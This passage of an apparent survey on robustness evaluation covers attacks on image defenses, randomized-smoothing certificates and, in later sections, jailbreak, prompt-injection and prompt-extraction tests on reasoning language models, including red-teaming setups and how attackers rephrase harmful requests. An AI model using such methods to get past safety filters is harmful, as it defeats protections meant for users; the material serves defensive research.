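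Raising the budget is another check, because accuracy should eventually fall to zero or chance level. When the budget rose from 2.0 to 3.0, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 0.6% under Square, but only from 79.6% to 57.6% under PGD from one start. A tester who had seen only the PGD results might have accepted them, since accuracy did fall as the budget grew.

Gradient-free attacks can also fail because of their own limitations. SignHunter, another black-box attack, left the same networks with 94.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. It tries only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, which uses an ℓ2 budget inefficiently.

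### Searching with labels alone

A decision-based attack uses even less information, because it sees only the predicted label. RayS, which Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, introduced, considers directions $d$ in which every color value moves up or down by the same amount, and looks for the direction with the shortest distance to a wrong label:

$$\min_{d\in\{-1,1\}^n} r(d),\qquad r(d)=\min\{r>0 : f(x+r\,d)\neq y\}.$$

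Here $f$ returns a label and $n$ is the number of color values. Suppose the best direction so far reaches a wrong label at a distance of 12/255. RayS reverses the direction's signs in one block of the image and queries the classifier at 12/255 along the new direction. If the label is still correct, RayS discards the new direction after that one query. Otherwise, it uses binary search to locate the boundary, perhaps at 10/255, and continues from there with smaller and smaller blocks. The attack succeeds once the distance is within the budget.

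Chen and Gu compared RayS with other attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, at a budget of about 8/255. All five are static defenses that use some form of adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Training method | PGD, usual loss | PGD, margin loss | Square | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
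| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the first two networks, RayS is slightly weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected of an attack that uses so little information. On the other three, it lowers accuracy by 10 to 22 points more than the best gradient attack does. Those three had looked the most robust, but they are the least robust under RayS. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 had lowered their accuracy by at most 2.4 points, which was too little to reveal the problem.

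Square didn't reveal the problem either. Its results are within about a point of those from margin-loss PGD on every network, although PGD uses gradients and Square doesn't. Both attacks minimize the same margin, and Chen and Gu think the loss was misleading them. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. If that probability is 40%, the runner-up may have 39%, or the other nine classes may have less than 7% each. The loss is the same in both cases, but the first image is much closer to being misclassified. Chen and Gu say similar examples exist for the margin. When a white-box attack and a score-based attack agree, a tester therefore needs to check whether they share a loss.

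### Anti-adversaries: confidence without robustness

In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Perez and colleagues (2021) proposed the purifier described earlier that makes the classifier more confident in its first guess. They presented black-box attacks as a realistic threat because some commercial services show customers only a model's predictions. In their tests, the defense improved robustness to two black-box attacks that rely on a model's scores, without lowering clean accuracy.

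If the classifier calls the incoming image a cat, it will call the purified image a cat with more confidence. The purifier $T$ therefore leaves the decision unchanged:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(T(x))=\arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

An image fools the defended model if and only if it fools the base model, so the two have the same true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues saw rare exceptions, which came from numerical error and disappeared with smaller steps.

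The defense changes the scores that attacks rely on. Suppose the base model gives an image a 60% probability of being a cat, and a small perturbation lowers this to 55%. An attacker can see that the perturbation helps. With the defense, both images might score 99.99% cat, so the attacker can no longer tell which is closer to being misclassified. This disrupts not only PGD but also Square and every other attack that depends on scores.

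Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% accuracy for their strongest model under a range of attacks that did not include transfer. Croce and colleagues ran RayS, a label-only attack, with 10,000 queries per image and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defense. Transferring adversarial images from the base model, a weakness that Alfarra and colleagues had pointed out, lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases. RayS therefore overestimated robustness by at least 2.9 points, but it correctly showed that the defense did not improve robustness.

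Alfarra and colleagues also tried decision-based attacks, and accuracy under these was 86.0% both with and without the defense. Clean accuracy was 88.0%, so the attacks barely worked even on the unprotected model. Croce and colleagues suspect that the attacks were run incorrectly or for too few iterations. Testing an attack on the unprotected model first would reveal this kind of weakness.

### The transfer trap

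Transfer tests that use AutoAttack's default settings have a hidden flaw. AutoAttack returns an altered image only if that image fools the model under attack. If the attack fails, or if the model already misclassified the clean image, AutoAttack returns the original. This doesn't affect measurements of the base model's accuracy, but a tester who passes the returned images to a defended model is partly testing it on clean images.

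The SODEF defense adds a neural differential equation layer to a base model that had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore failed on 539 of 1,000 images and returned them unaltered. Suppose the same images are reused to test the defended model. If it classifies the 539 clean images correctly, its accuracy is at least 53.9%, and every altered image that fails to transfer raises it further. This kind of test can make a defense look better than its base model but almost never worse.

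The altered images are also weak, because AutoAttack doesn't go on to increase the model's confidence in a wrong label after finding one. A small change by the defense may therefore restore the right label, as it did for Hedge Defense against the Square attack.

Croce and colleagues avoided both problems by running a version of PGD on every image and keeping the perturbed image with the highest loss, whether or not it fooled the base model. They repeated this with several losses and counted the attack as successful if any of the resulting images fooled the defended model.

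They found the same problem in the evaluation of contrastive reversal, a defense that Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*. The defense makes altered copies of the incoming image and compares their internal features using a small network trained on clean images. Features should be similar only among copies of the same image. Mao and colleagues observed that attacks on the classifier disturb this pattern even though the attacker doesn't target it. The defense takes 40 steps to restore the pattern and then classifies the result.

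| Test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | SODEF | Contrastive reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Transferred AutoAttack images | 60.9% | 67.0% |
| Transferred high-loss images | 52.2% | 63.9% |
| Attack on the whole defense | 49.28% | 58.4% |

Transferred AutoAttack images made SODEF look seven points more robust than its base model, but high-loss images made it look slightly less robust. The last SODEF figure comes from Lee and Kim, who used gradients through the whole defense and compared their result with a base accuracy of 53.69%.

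For contrastive reversal, Mao and colleagues reported 67.79% accuracy under transferred AutoAttack, 64.64% under PGD and 63.83% under another single attack. AutoAttack is a suite of strong attacks, so it should have left the lowest accuracy of the three. Using high-loss images removes only about three points of the apparent improvement. The defense still seemed to add 4.5 points until an adaptive attack removed them.

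Part of that remaining gain may have come from an oddity in the released code, which compared each image with other attacked images in the same batch. Croce and colleagues wrote a version that instead used a separate set of images the attacker could not see. In that version, transferred images alone were enough to show that the defense did not improve on the base model.

A transferred attack can also overstate robustness when every image is properly altered, because it is computed without the defense. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy with AID-Purifier was 62.0% on images made to attack the base model, but 29.1% when the attack was computed through the purifier.

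### Why passing these checks proves little

DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, passed both kinds of check. Nie and colleagues followed the recommendations of Croce and colleagues and reported that transferred AutoAttack images left 89.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as on clean images. AutoAttack had reduced the undefended classifier to 0%, so weak attack images don't explain the result. The gradient-free Square attack left 85.42%, compared with 0.33% for the undefended classifier. The white-box attack, AutoAttack on the whole defense, was the strongest of the three, as expected, and left 70.64%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the Square result showed DiffPure's "insensitivity to gradient masking".

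Later attacks with better gradients reduced accuracy to below 50%. The earlier white-box attack was much too weak, but Square was even weaker, so it could not reveal the problem. Square decides whether to keep a change by comparing scores before and after it. DiffPure's random noise also changes those scores, so a useless change can look helpful by chance. Mahmood and colleagues excluded query-based attacks from their study for this reason, citing evidence that even a little random noise can defeat such attacks. Square's failure against a randomized purifier is therefore weak evidence that the purifier is robust.

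The five warning signs of gradient masking listed earlier have the same limitation. Athalye and colleagues, who drew up the list, warned that it might not cover every case, but designers of randomized defenses began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that their gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or activations,

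$$\tilde{v}_i=v_i+\alpha_i\,\eta,$$

where $v_i$ is the original value, $\eta$ is the noise and training sets its strength $\alpha_i$. The network also goes through adversarial training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues tested the noise defense on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255. Ten steps of PGD left 50.94% accuracy for an adversarially trained network without the noise and 60.60% for one version with it. When they used EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 runs, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. In every version they tried, the noise seemed to help against ordinary PGD but made the network less robust against PGD with EOT.

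The warning signs were probably missing because the noisy gradient was poor but not useless. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that even this may not catch every case.

Mahmood and colleagues tried a stronger black-box attacker, who adapts to the defense without access to its internals. The attacker sends training images to the defended system, trains a substitute network on the labels it returns, then runs white-box attacks on the substitute and transfers the results to the defended system. Of nine published defenses, seven improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network under all of these attacks. One of the seven, which used activation functions designed to mask gradients, performed about the same as no defense or slightly worse.

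Both exceptions were detectors, which return no class label for the images they reject, so the attacker has less data for training the substitute. One raised accuracy by 66.7 points against the strongest attack but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. The other raised accuracy by 31.9 points. It was the noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues had completely evaded with a white-box attack, so its success against an adaptive black-box attacker did not mean it was robust to one who knew how it worked.

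A successful attack can refute a claim of robustness whatever other tests have found. The most a tester can do with attacks is run several kinds and count an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail on it. Croce and colleagues did this for a larger SODEF model with a reported accuracy of 71.28%. Its accuracy was 65.02% on transferred high-loss images and 64.20% when these were combined with AutoAttack. The lower figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because no number of failed attacks can rule out a successful one.

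## Asking for a certificate instead of an attack result

A certificate covers every perturbation in the budget, including those that no attack has found. Randomized smoothing, itself a test-time defense, is one of the main sources of certificates for large image classifiers. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

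### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move an image without changing the outcome of this vote. Let $f$ be the base classifier and $\epsilon$ Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every value in the image from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier is

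$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big).$$

If the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and all other votes go to one other class, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. If the winning class gets 80% of the votes instead, the radius is about 0.42.

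The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centered on the original image and one on the attacked image. The attacker can move the center but does not control the noise, so a small perturbation leaves the clouds mostly overlapping. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes when the cloud moves by $\delta$, given only that the winning class had a share $p_A$ before the move. With two classes, it is a classifier whose boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$. Even for this classifier, the winning class keeps a share of

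$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example with 99% of the votes, a perturbation of length 1 reduces the share to $\Phi(2.33-2)$, or about 63%. The share falls to 50% only at a length of 1.16. Every other base classifier with the same original share keeps at least as many votes, so the result holds for all perturbations within that radius, however the attacker finds them.

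The theorem holds for any $f$, including a network of any size or a random procedure. Its radius is the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

A certificate guarantees that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

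### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They classified 100 noisy copies of the image to pick a candidate label, then 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower confidence bound on that label's share. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius in the example drops from 1.16 to 1.14. For each image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that sampling error makes the stated radius too large.

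The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx 0.99993$, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius to only about 4.3σ. Certifying a large radius therefore requires strong noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100. When predicting, the system abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain often by making the vote nearly even, but the certificate still rules out a wrong answer except with small probability.

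### Putting a diffusion model in front

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In 2020 Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as $f$. Their weak denoiser limited certified accuracy on ImageNet to 33% at a radius of 0.5.

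Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced it with a publicly available diffusion model and also used a publicly available classifier, without retraining either. Diffusion models shrink an image slightly when they add noise, so the two kinds of noise have to be matched. Carlini and colleagues chose the diffusion timestep $t$ at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

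where $\alpha_t$ falls as the diffusion noise grows. They multiplied the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, denoised it and classified the result.

They ran the diffusion model once per noisy copy instead of taking many small steps. The usual process adds fresh noise at each step and tends to create false details, which can change the picture's class. Several steps can help if they add no noise. With the strongest noise on CIFAR-10, a deterministic 18-step method raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies a process with several random steps and also found that the noise added at those steps lowered clean accuracy.

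The table shows certified accuracy for several methods at different ℓ2 radii, with pixel values scaled to [0, 1]. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures are for a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images; without fine-tuning, the figures were 63.0% and 32.1%.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a noise-trained classifier (2019) | 49% | 29% | 43% | 22% |
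| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33% | 6% | 41% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing (2022) | 71.1% | 38.1% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| DiffSmooth (2023) | 77.2% | 53.0% | 65.6% | 43.6% |
| Diffusion classifier (2024) | – | – | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Training on denoising errors (2025) | 74% | 56% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of weaker noise after denoising and averages the predictions of a classifier trained to handle it. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier, choosing the class label that helps it denoise the image best. This gives the highest CIFAR-10 figure at 0.5 but takes at least 100 million network evaluations per image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier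 on the denoising errors that mislead it most. Its ImageNet results come from only 100 images, so its lead over *DiffSmooth* at 1.5 could be due to chance.

More computation per image did not always raise certified accuracy. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) denoises each noisy copy several times with different random draws and takes a vote. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the single-pass method, using similar classifiers on ImageNet. With five votes, DensePure raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 61.0% to 64.6% but lowered it at 1.0 from 41.4% to 38.4%. The time to certify one image rose from about 4 minutes to 52 minutes. Lei and colleagues also trained a single network to handle noisy images directly. It certified an image in 6 seconds and reached 62.6% at 0.5 and 45.2% at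 1.0.

### Why the certified version survived

DiffPure and diffusion denoised smoothing use the same kind of model in nearly the same way, but the evidence for DiffPure came from attacks that turned out to be too weak. The certified figures for diffusion denoised smoothing depend only on a known noise distribution and a count of the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the clean image. Computing them involves no attack, so a poor gradient can't inflate them, and the proof already covers any stronger attack within the certified radius.

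DiffPure also starts by adding Gaussian noise, so the same theorem would apply if someone ran it many times and counted the votes. Its usual CIFAR-10 setting corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. Even if 99.99% of the runs on a clean image gave the right label, the certified radius would be only about 0.62, far below the 1.74 needed to cover the usual budget of 8/255. This proof therefore could not support DiffPure's original claim at that budget.

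The certificate requires noise that the attacker can't predict. If the system reuses known random draws, the vote becomes a fixed function of the image and the theorem no longer applies.

The proof also requires the same noise level for the original and the attacked image. Jeong and Shin (2023) report in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that several earlier methods chose the noise level separately for each image, and that later work found their certificates invalid. When the noise level depends on the image, an attack could change it.

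Jeong and Shin instead try the strongest noise first and move to weaker noise if the vote isn't clear enough. Their certificate also has to show that no perturbation within the radius can make one of the earlier, noisier votes pick a different label. In one comparison, combining this method with a fine-tuned diffusion model raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also varies the noise from image to image, using a separate network to estimate the best level.

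*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by calculating the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. Such a certificate holds for the real network only if the proof also accounts for the approximation error.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An ℓ2 certificate gives little protection against an attacker who can change every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only

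$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.009\approx\frac{2.3}{255}.$$

On a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, the same radius guarantees robustness only to changes of about 0.33/255 per pixel, less than one brightness step. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 27.0% at a radius of 1.75, which is just enough to cover 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks score about 74 or 75% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The difference in true robustness may be smaller, because certified accuracy is a lower bound and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

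Smoothing also lowers accuracy on clean images. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used on ImageNet gets 88.6% of clean images right. With smoothing, its accuracy fell to 82.8% at the lowest of their three noise levels and 60.0% at the highest, the only level that could certify a radius of 2.0.

The damage extends to tasks other than classification. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) placed one-step diffusion denoising in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. With strong noise, the classification accuracy of DINOv2's smallest version on clean images fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, and its score for finding pictures of the same building fell from 84.5 to 62.0. The largest version's error in estimating depth rose by 57%. Weak noise barely affected performance on clean images, but an attack that ignored the denoiser still reduced classification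 accuracy to 2.2%. These experiments did not calculate certificates, so they do not show what a certified vote would achieve.

A certificate can come from the network's design instead of random noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, a property called 1-Lipschitz. In a two-class version, if an image's score is 0.7 away from the decision boundary, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.7 can change the label. Checking this takes a single forward pass, with no random sampling that could mislead. Earlier networks of this kind worked poorly on large datasets, but *LipNeXt* scales to between one and two billion parameters and improves on them by up to 8 points on ImageNet at a radius of 1.

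### Certificates for language models

Text has no counterpart to a pixel budget, so researchers who certify language models usually assume the attacker can add or replace only a limited number of tokens (words or word fragments), or control only a limited number of retrieved documents.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defense against adversarial tokens added to a prompt. To guard against an attacker who appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, the defense runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on versions with the last 1, 2, and so on up to 20 tokens erased. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the defense catches the attack whenever the filter would flag that request alone.

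The proof doesn't cover reworded requests, because erasing tokens can't recover the original wording. The number of checks also grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 30-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens, the defense needs 4,526 checks, and each one could mistakenly reject a harmless prompt.

Smoothing over random edits can give a proof similar to the one for images. RanMASK, a defense for text classifiers from 2021, hides most of the words in each copy of a text and takes a vote. Suppose each copy of a 100-word text shows 10 random words, and the attacker has replaced 5 of the 100. The chance that a copy shows none of the replaced words is

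$$\binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.58.$$

The attacker can therefore influence at most about 42% of the votes. In a two-class task, the attacker cannot change the label if it had more than 92% of the votes before the attack. This condition is hard to meet because the classifier has to be right almost every time after seeing a tenth of the text.

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) looks similar but has a weaker guarantee. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the model's responses amount to a jailbreak. Its theorem assumes that an attack fails once a certain number of its characters change. This was reasonable for the machine-generated strings that the defense was built to stop, but an attack written in ordinary language may survive such changes, and then the theorem does not apply. Unlike Cohen's theorem, this one depends on how fragile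 the attack is, so SmoothLLM is better understood as a heuristic with a conditional analysis.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives bounds for randomized text defenses that hold for every attack of a given size. For one form of smoothing, the bounds cover an average of 2.02 replaced tokens or 6.41 appended ones. Many jailbreaks rewrite the whole prompt, which is a much larger change.

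For systems that look up documents before answering, RobustRAG (2024) assumes a limit on how many documents the attacker controls instead of on how much text changes. The model answers from each document separately, and the system combines the answers. In a multiple-choice version with ten documents, if eight support the right answer and two support another, an attacker who replaces any two with arbitrary text can only narrow the vote to six against four. The guarantee assumes that the question and the other documents are unchanged, and the method suits questions that a single document can answer.

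None of these proofs deals with the chain of thought. A smoothing proof could cover a reasoning model's final answer, because it allows $f$ to be any random procedure, including one that writes thousands of words before answering. The system would have to generate a complete chain of thought for each edited copy of the prompt, so at 5,000 tokens per chain, a vote of 1,000 copies would take five million tokens for one answer. Longer reasoning would enlarge the certified set of changes only if it made the model give the same answer on more of the edited copies. Because the certificate would cover only the final answer, it would not rule out harmful content in the reasoning or harmful actions that an agent takes before answering.

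## Testing the claim that longer reasoning makes language models robust

No certificate covers the chain of thought, so the evidence that longer reasoning makes a model robust comes from failed attacks. As with image defenses, testers should design the attack for the defended system, here a model that reasons, and measure the base model separately. They should also increase the attacker's effort along with the defender's, because a weak attack makes any amount of reasoning look sufficient.

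### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In January 2025 Zaremba and colleagues reported tests of two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much reasoning they asked the models to do and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. More reasoning makes the models better at ordinary tasks, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Adversarial training for text would also require developers to know in advance which changes an attacker might make.

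Most of the tasks have a clear right answer, because people often disagree about whether a response breaks a safety policy. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt tells the model to ignore everything inside a marked block. The attacker can write anything in the block except the marker that closes it. The model must then solve a problem such as 72 × 77, for which the correct answer is 5,544. Depending on the experiment, the attacker tries to make the model respond with 42, with the correct answer plus one (5,545), or with seven times the correct answer (38,808). Harder versions use problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions.

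In a web task, the model gets a factual question and a page that contains both the answer and injected instructions to output a particular word. Another task tests whether the model obeys unambiguous rules from OpenAI's specification for its models. For less clear-cut cases, Zaremba and colleagues took 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark.

| Attack | Adapted to the model under test? | Measure of the attacker's effort |
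|---|---|---|
| Many-shot: many examples of the behavior the attacker wants | No | Length of the prompt |
| 35 known jailbreaks | No | Fixed |
| Instructions injected into a web page | Not described as adaptive | Number of injections |
| A language model that revises its attack after each failure | Yes | Up to 25 attempts |
| White-box optimization of the model's input vectors | Yes | Number of vectors, their size and optimization steps |
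| Human red-teamers, who search for successful attacks by hand | Yes | Not varied |
| Altered images | No, made for other models | Not varied |

On the arithmetic tasks, longer many-shot prompts helped the attacker, but at any fixed prompt length the attack success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, success rose before it fell, probably because a model that barely reasons can't carry out the attacker's instruction either. On the web task, success fell to zero in most settings.

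The attacking language model produced a similar pattern on arithmetic, but some of the link between computation and failed attacks may come from how Zaremba and colleagues measured computation. They measured the defender's computation over a whole series of attempts, which ended at the first success, so a series with more failures lasts longer and tends to use more computation. Their plots also separate the results by number of attempts, but this may not fully remove the effect.

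When the same attacking model worked on harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, because the attacker usually begins by removing the harmful intent from the request, and the answer to the reworded request may break no rule. For example, a model refused to explain how to plagiarize academic work without getting caught, but gave a general description when asked how people had done this in the past. The automatic grader counted that description as a successful attack, although Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in it.

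This explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment can't show a benefit from reasoning either. Reasoning did help with harmful requests against the fixed list of 35 jailbreaks. The score, which averages the worst 10% of responses to each request, improved almost steadily as the models reasoned longer. The improvement appeared against prewritten attacks but not against an attacker who could rephrase the request, and a real attacker can also choose ambiguous wording.

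### What the human red-teamers found

Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had collected 20 successful prompts for each level. Zaremba and colleagues then tested each level on the 80 prompts collected at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
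| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

At the lowest reasoning level, attacks took an average of 11.0 attempts per success, so about 9% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 4% at the highest level. The highest level therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, but the red-teamers still found all 20 prompts. The middle three levels show no trend. With only 20 successes per level, chance alone could easily move each average by about a fifth.

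The transfer results are harder to interpret because each reasoning level was tested on a different set of prompts. The lowest level was tested only on prompts that had worked at higher levels, and the highest only on prompts that had worked at lower levels. Some of the drop from 36% to 19% may therefore come from differences between the prompts. Transferred attacks are also a weaker test than new ones, as they were for image defenses.

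Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model needs to meet to respond safely under attack:

- It can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data.
- There are safety rules that specify what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
- It knows those rules.
- It can apply them to particular cases, including the unfamiliar ones that attackers create.

Their experiments concern only the last condition. They compare the model to a judge who decides better with more time to think but still depends on someone else to write clear laws. They claim that more reasoning improves robustness in a variety of settings, but they say that these models can be broken and that stronger attacks may exist.

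One objection is that the claim presents a general gain in ability as a gain in safety, which critics call "safetywashing". Zaremba and colleagues reply that more capable models aren't automatically more robust, since earlier research found that models trained with more computation did worse on similar jailbreak tests. This reply is stronger for jailbreaks than for the arithmetic tasks, where a model resists the attack by reading its instructions carefully and calculating correctly, which are general abilities.

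Zaremba and colleagues' evaluation was more careful than those of most early image defenses because it included adaptive attacks and varied the effort of both attacker and defender. But the attacking language model had at most 25 attempts, and they tested only models from the o1 family. They also compared each model only with itself using less reasoning. This can isolate the effect of longer reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a reasoning model is more robust than a similar model that answers directly.

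### Open models and fixed attacks

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to set thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the model reaches its budget, the program ends the reasoning and prompts the model for its final answer. If the model would end its reasoning early, the program adds the word "Wait" so that it continues.

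The first results cover only the final answer, as if the attacker could not see the reasoning; the trend reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself. They used three existing sets of attacks:

- **Prompt injection.** A text that the model has to process contains an unrelated instruction, which the model should ignore. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these instructions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000.
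- **Prompt extraction.** A user tries to get the model to reveal a secret phrase from its instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret in about 60% of cases at the smallest budget and about 80% at the largest.
- **Harmful requests.** The model should refuse requests from 45 categories, such as help with writing malware. Longer reasoning brought no clear gain. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget.

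Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. A model that reasons longer is more likely to notice and apply that rule. For harmful requests, they suspect that ambiguity limits the benefit, as Zaremba and colleagues had suggested.

These experiments confirm that the effect also occurs in models other than OpenAI's. They are weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the attacks came from fixed collections and were not adapted to the model or its budget. This is like testing an image purifier on images made to attack another network. Even under these attacks, QwQ-32B with a 16,000-token budget followed about a quarter of the injected instructions.

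The lowest budget is also a questionable baseline. Developers train these models to reason at length, so a model cut off after 100 tokens has to answer before it finishes reasoning, and it may do worse than it would with no reasoning. Some of the rise from 35% to 75% could therefore come from removing the harm of the early cutoff rather than from a benefit of longer reasoning.

Reasoning does not appear to help against an attacker who can alter the model's internal processing instead of its input. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), two small reasoning models were less robust to such an attack than 12 defenses built on models without reasoning training.

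### Why reasoning helped less with attacked images

Adversarial images can test whether reasoning corrects a model's initial misreading of its input. Zaremba and colleagues ran o1-v, a version of o1 with vision, on the Attack-Bard dataset and reported that accuracy improved with more reasoning. Attack-Bard contains 200 photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255, which its creators optimized on several other models so that the images would also fool Google's Bard.

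*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that the improvement was small. The attack's success rate fell from 46% at first to 39% with the most reasoning tested. This was a transfer attack made without access to o1-v, so a white-box attack would probably succeed more often.

To see where the process fails, McDonald and colleagues split it between two models. One model described each attacked image in words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, then chose a label using only the description. LLaVA, an ordinary vision-language model, described an attacked photograph of a water bird as a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. Across the dataset, more reasoning by Claude did not improve robustness when LLaVA wrote the descriptions, since reasoning can't recover information that the attack has removed from the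 description.

McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which is that extra computation adds more robustness when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In their account, reasoning helps a model follow a rule such as "ignore the text in the image", but only if the model can interpret the attacked image well enough to apply the rule. Adversarial training makes attacked images more familiar to the model, so it should make later reasoning more useful.

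They tested this on three versions of LLaVA. The original had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA uses an image encoder, the part that converts pixels into internal features, fine-tuned on images with perturbations of up to 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA's developers used adversarial training at 8/255 both to train the encoder from scratch and to teach the whole model to answer questions about images. Under attack, the three models averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, in that order, on four captioning and question-answering tests.

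### White-box attacks on the three LLaVA models

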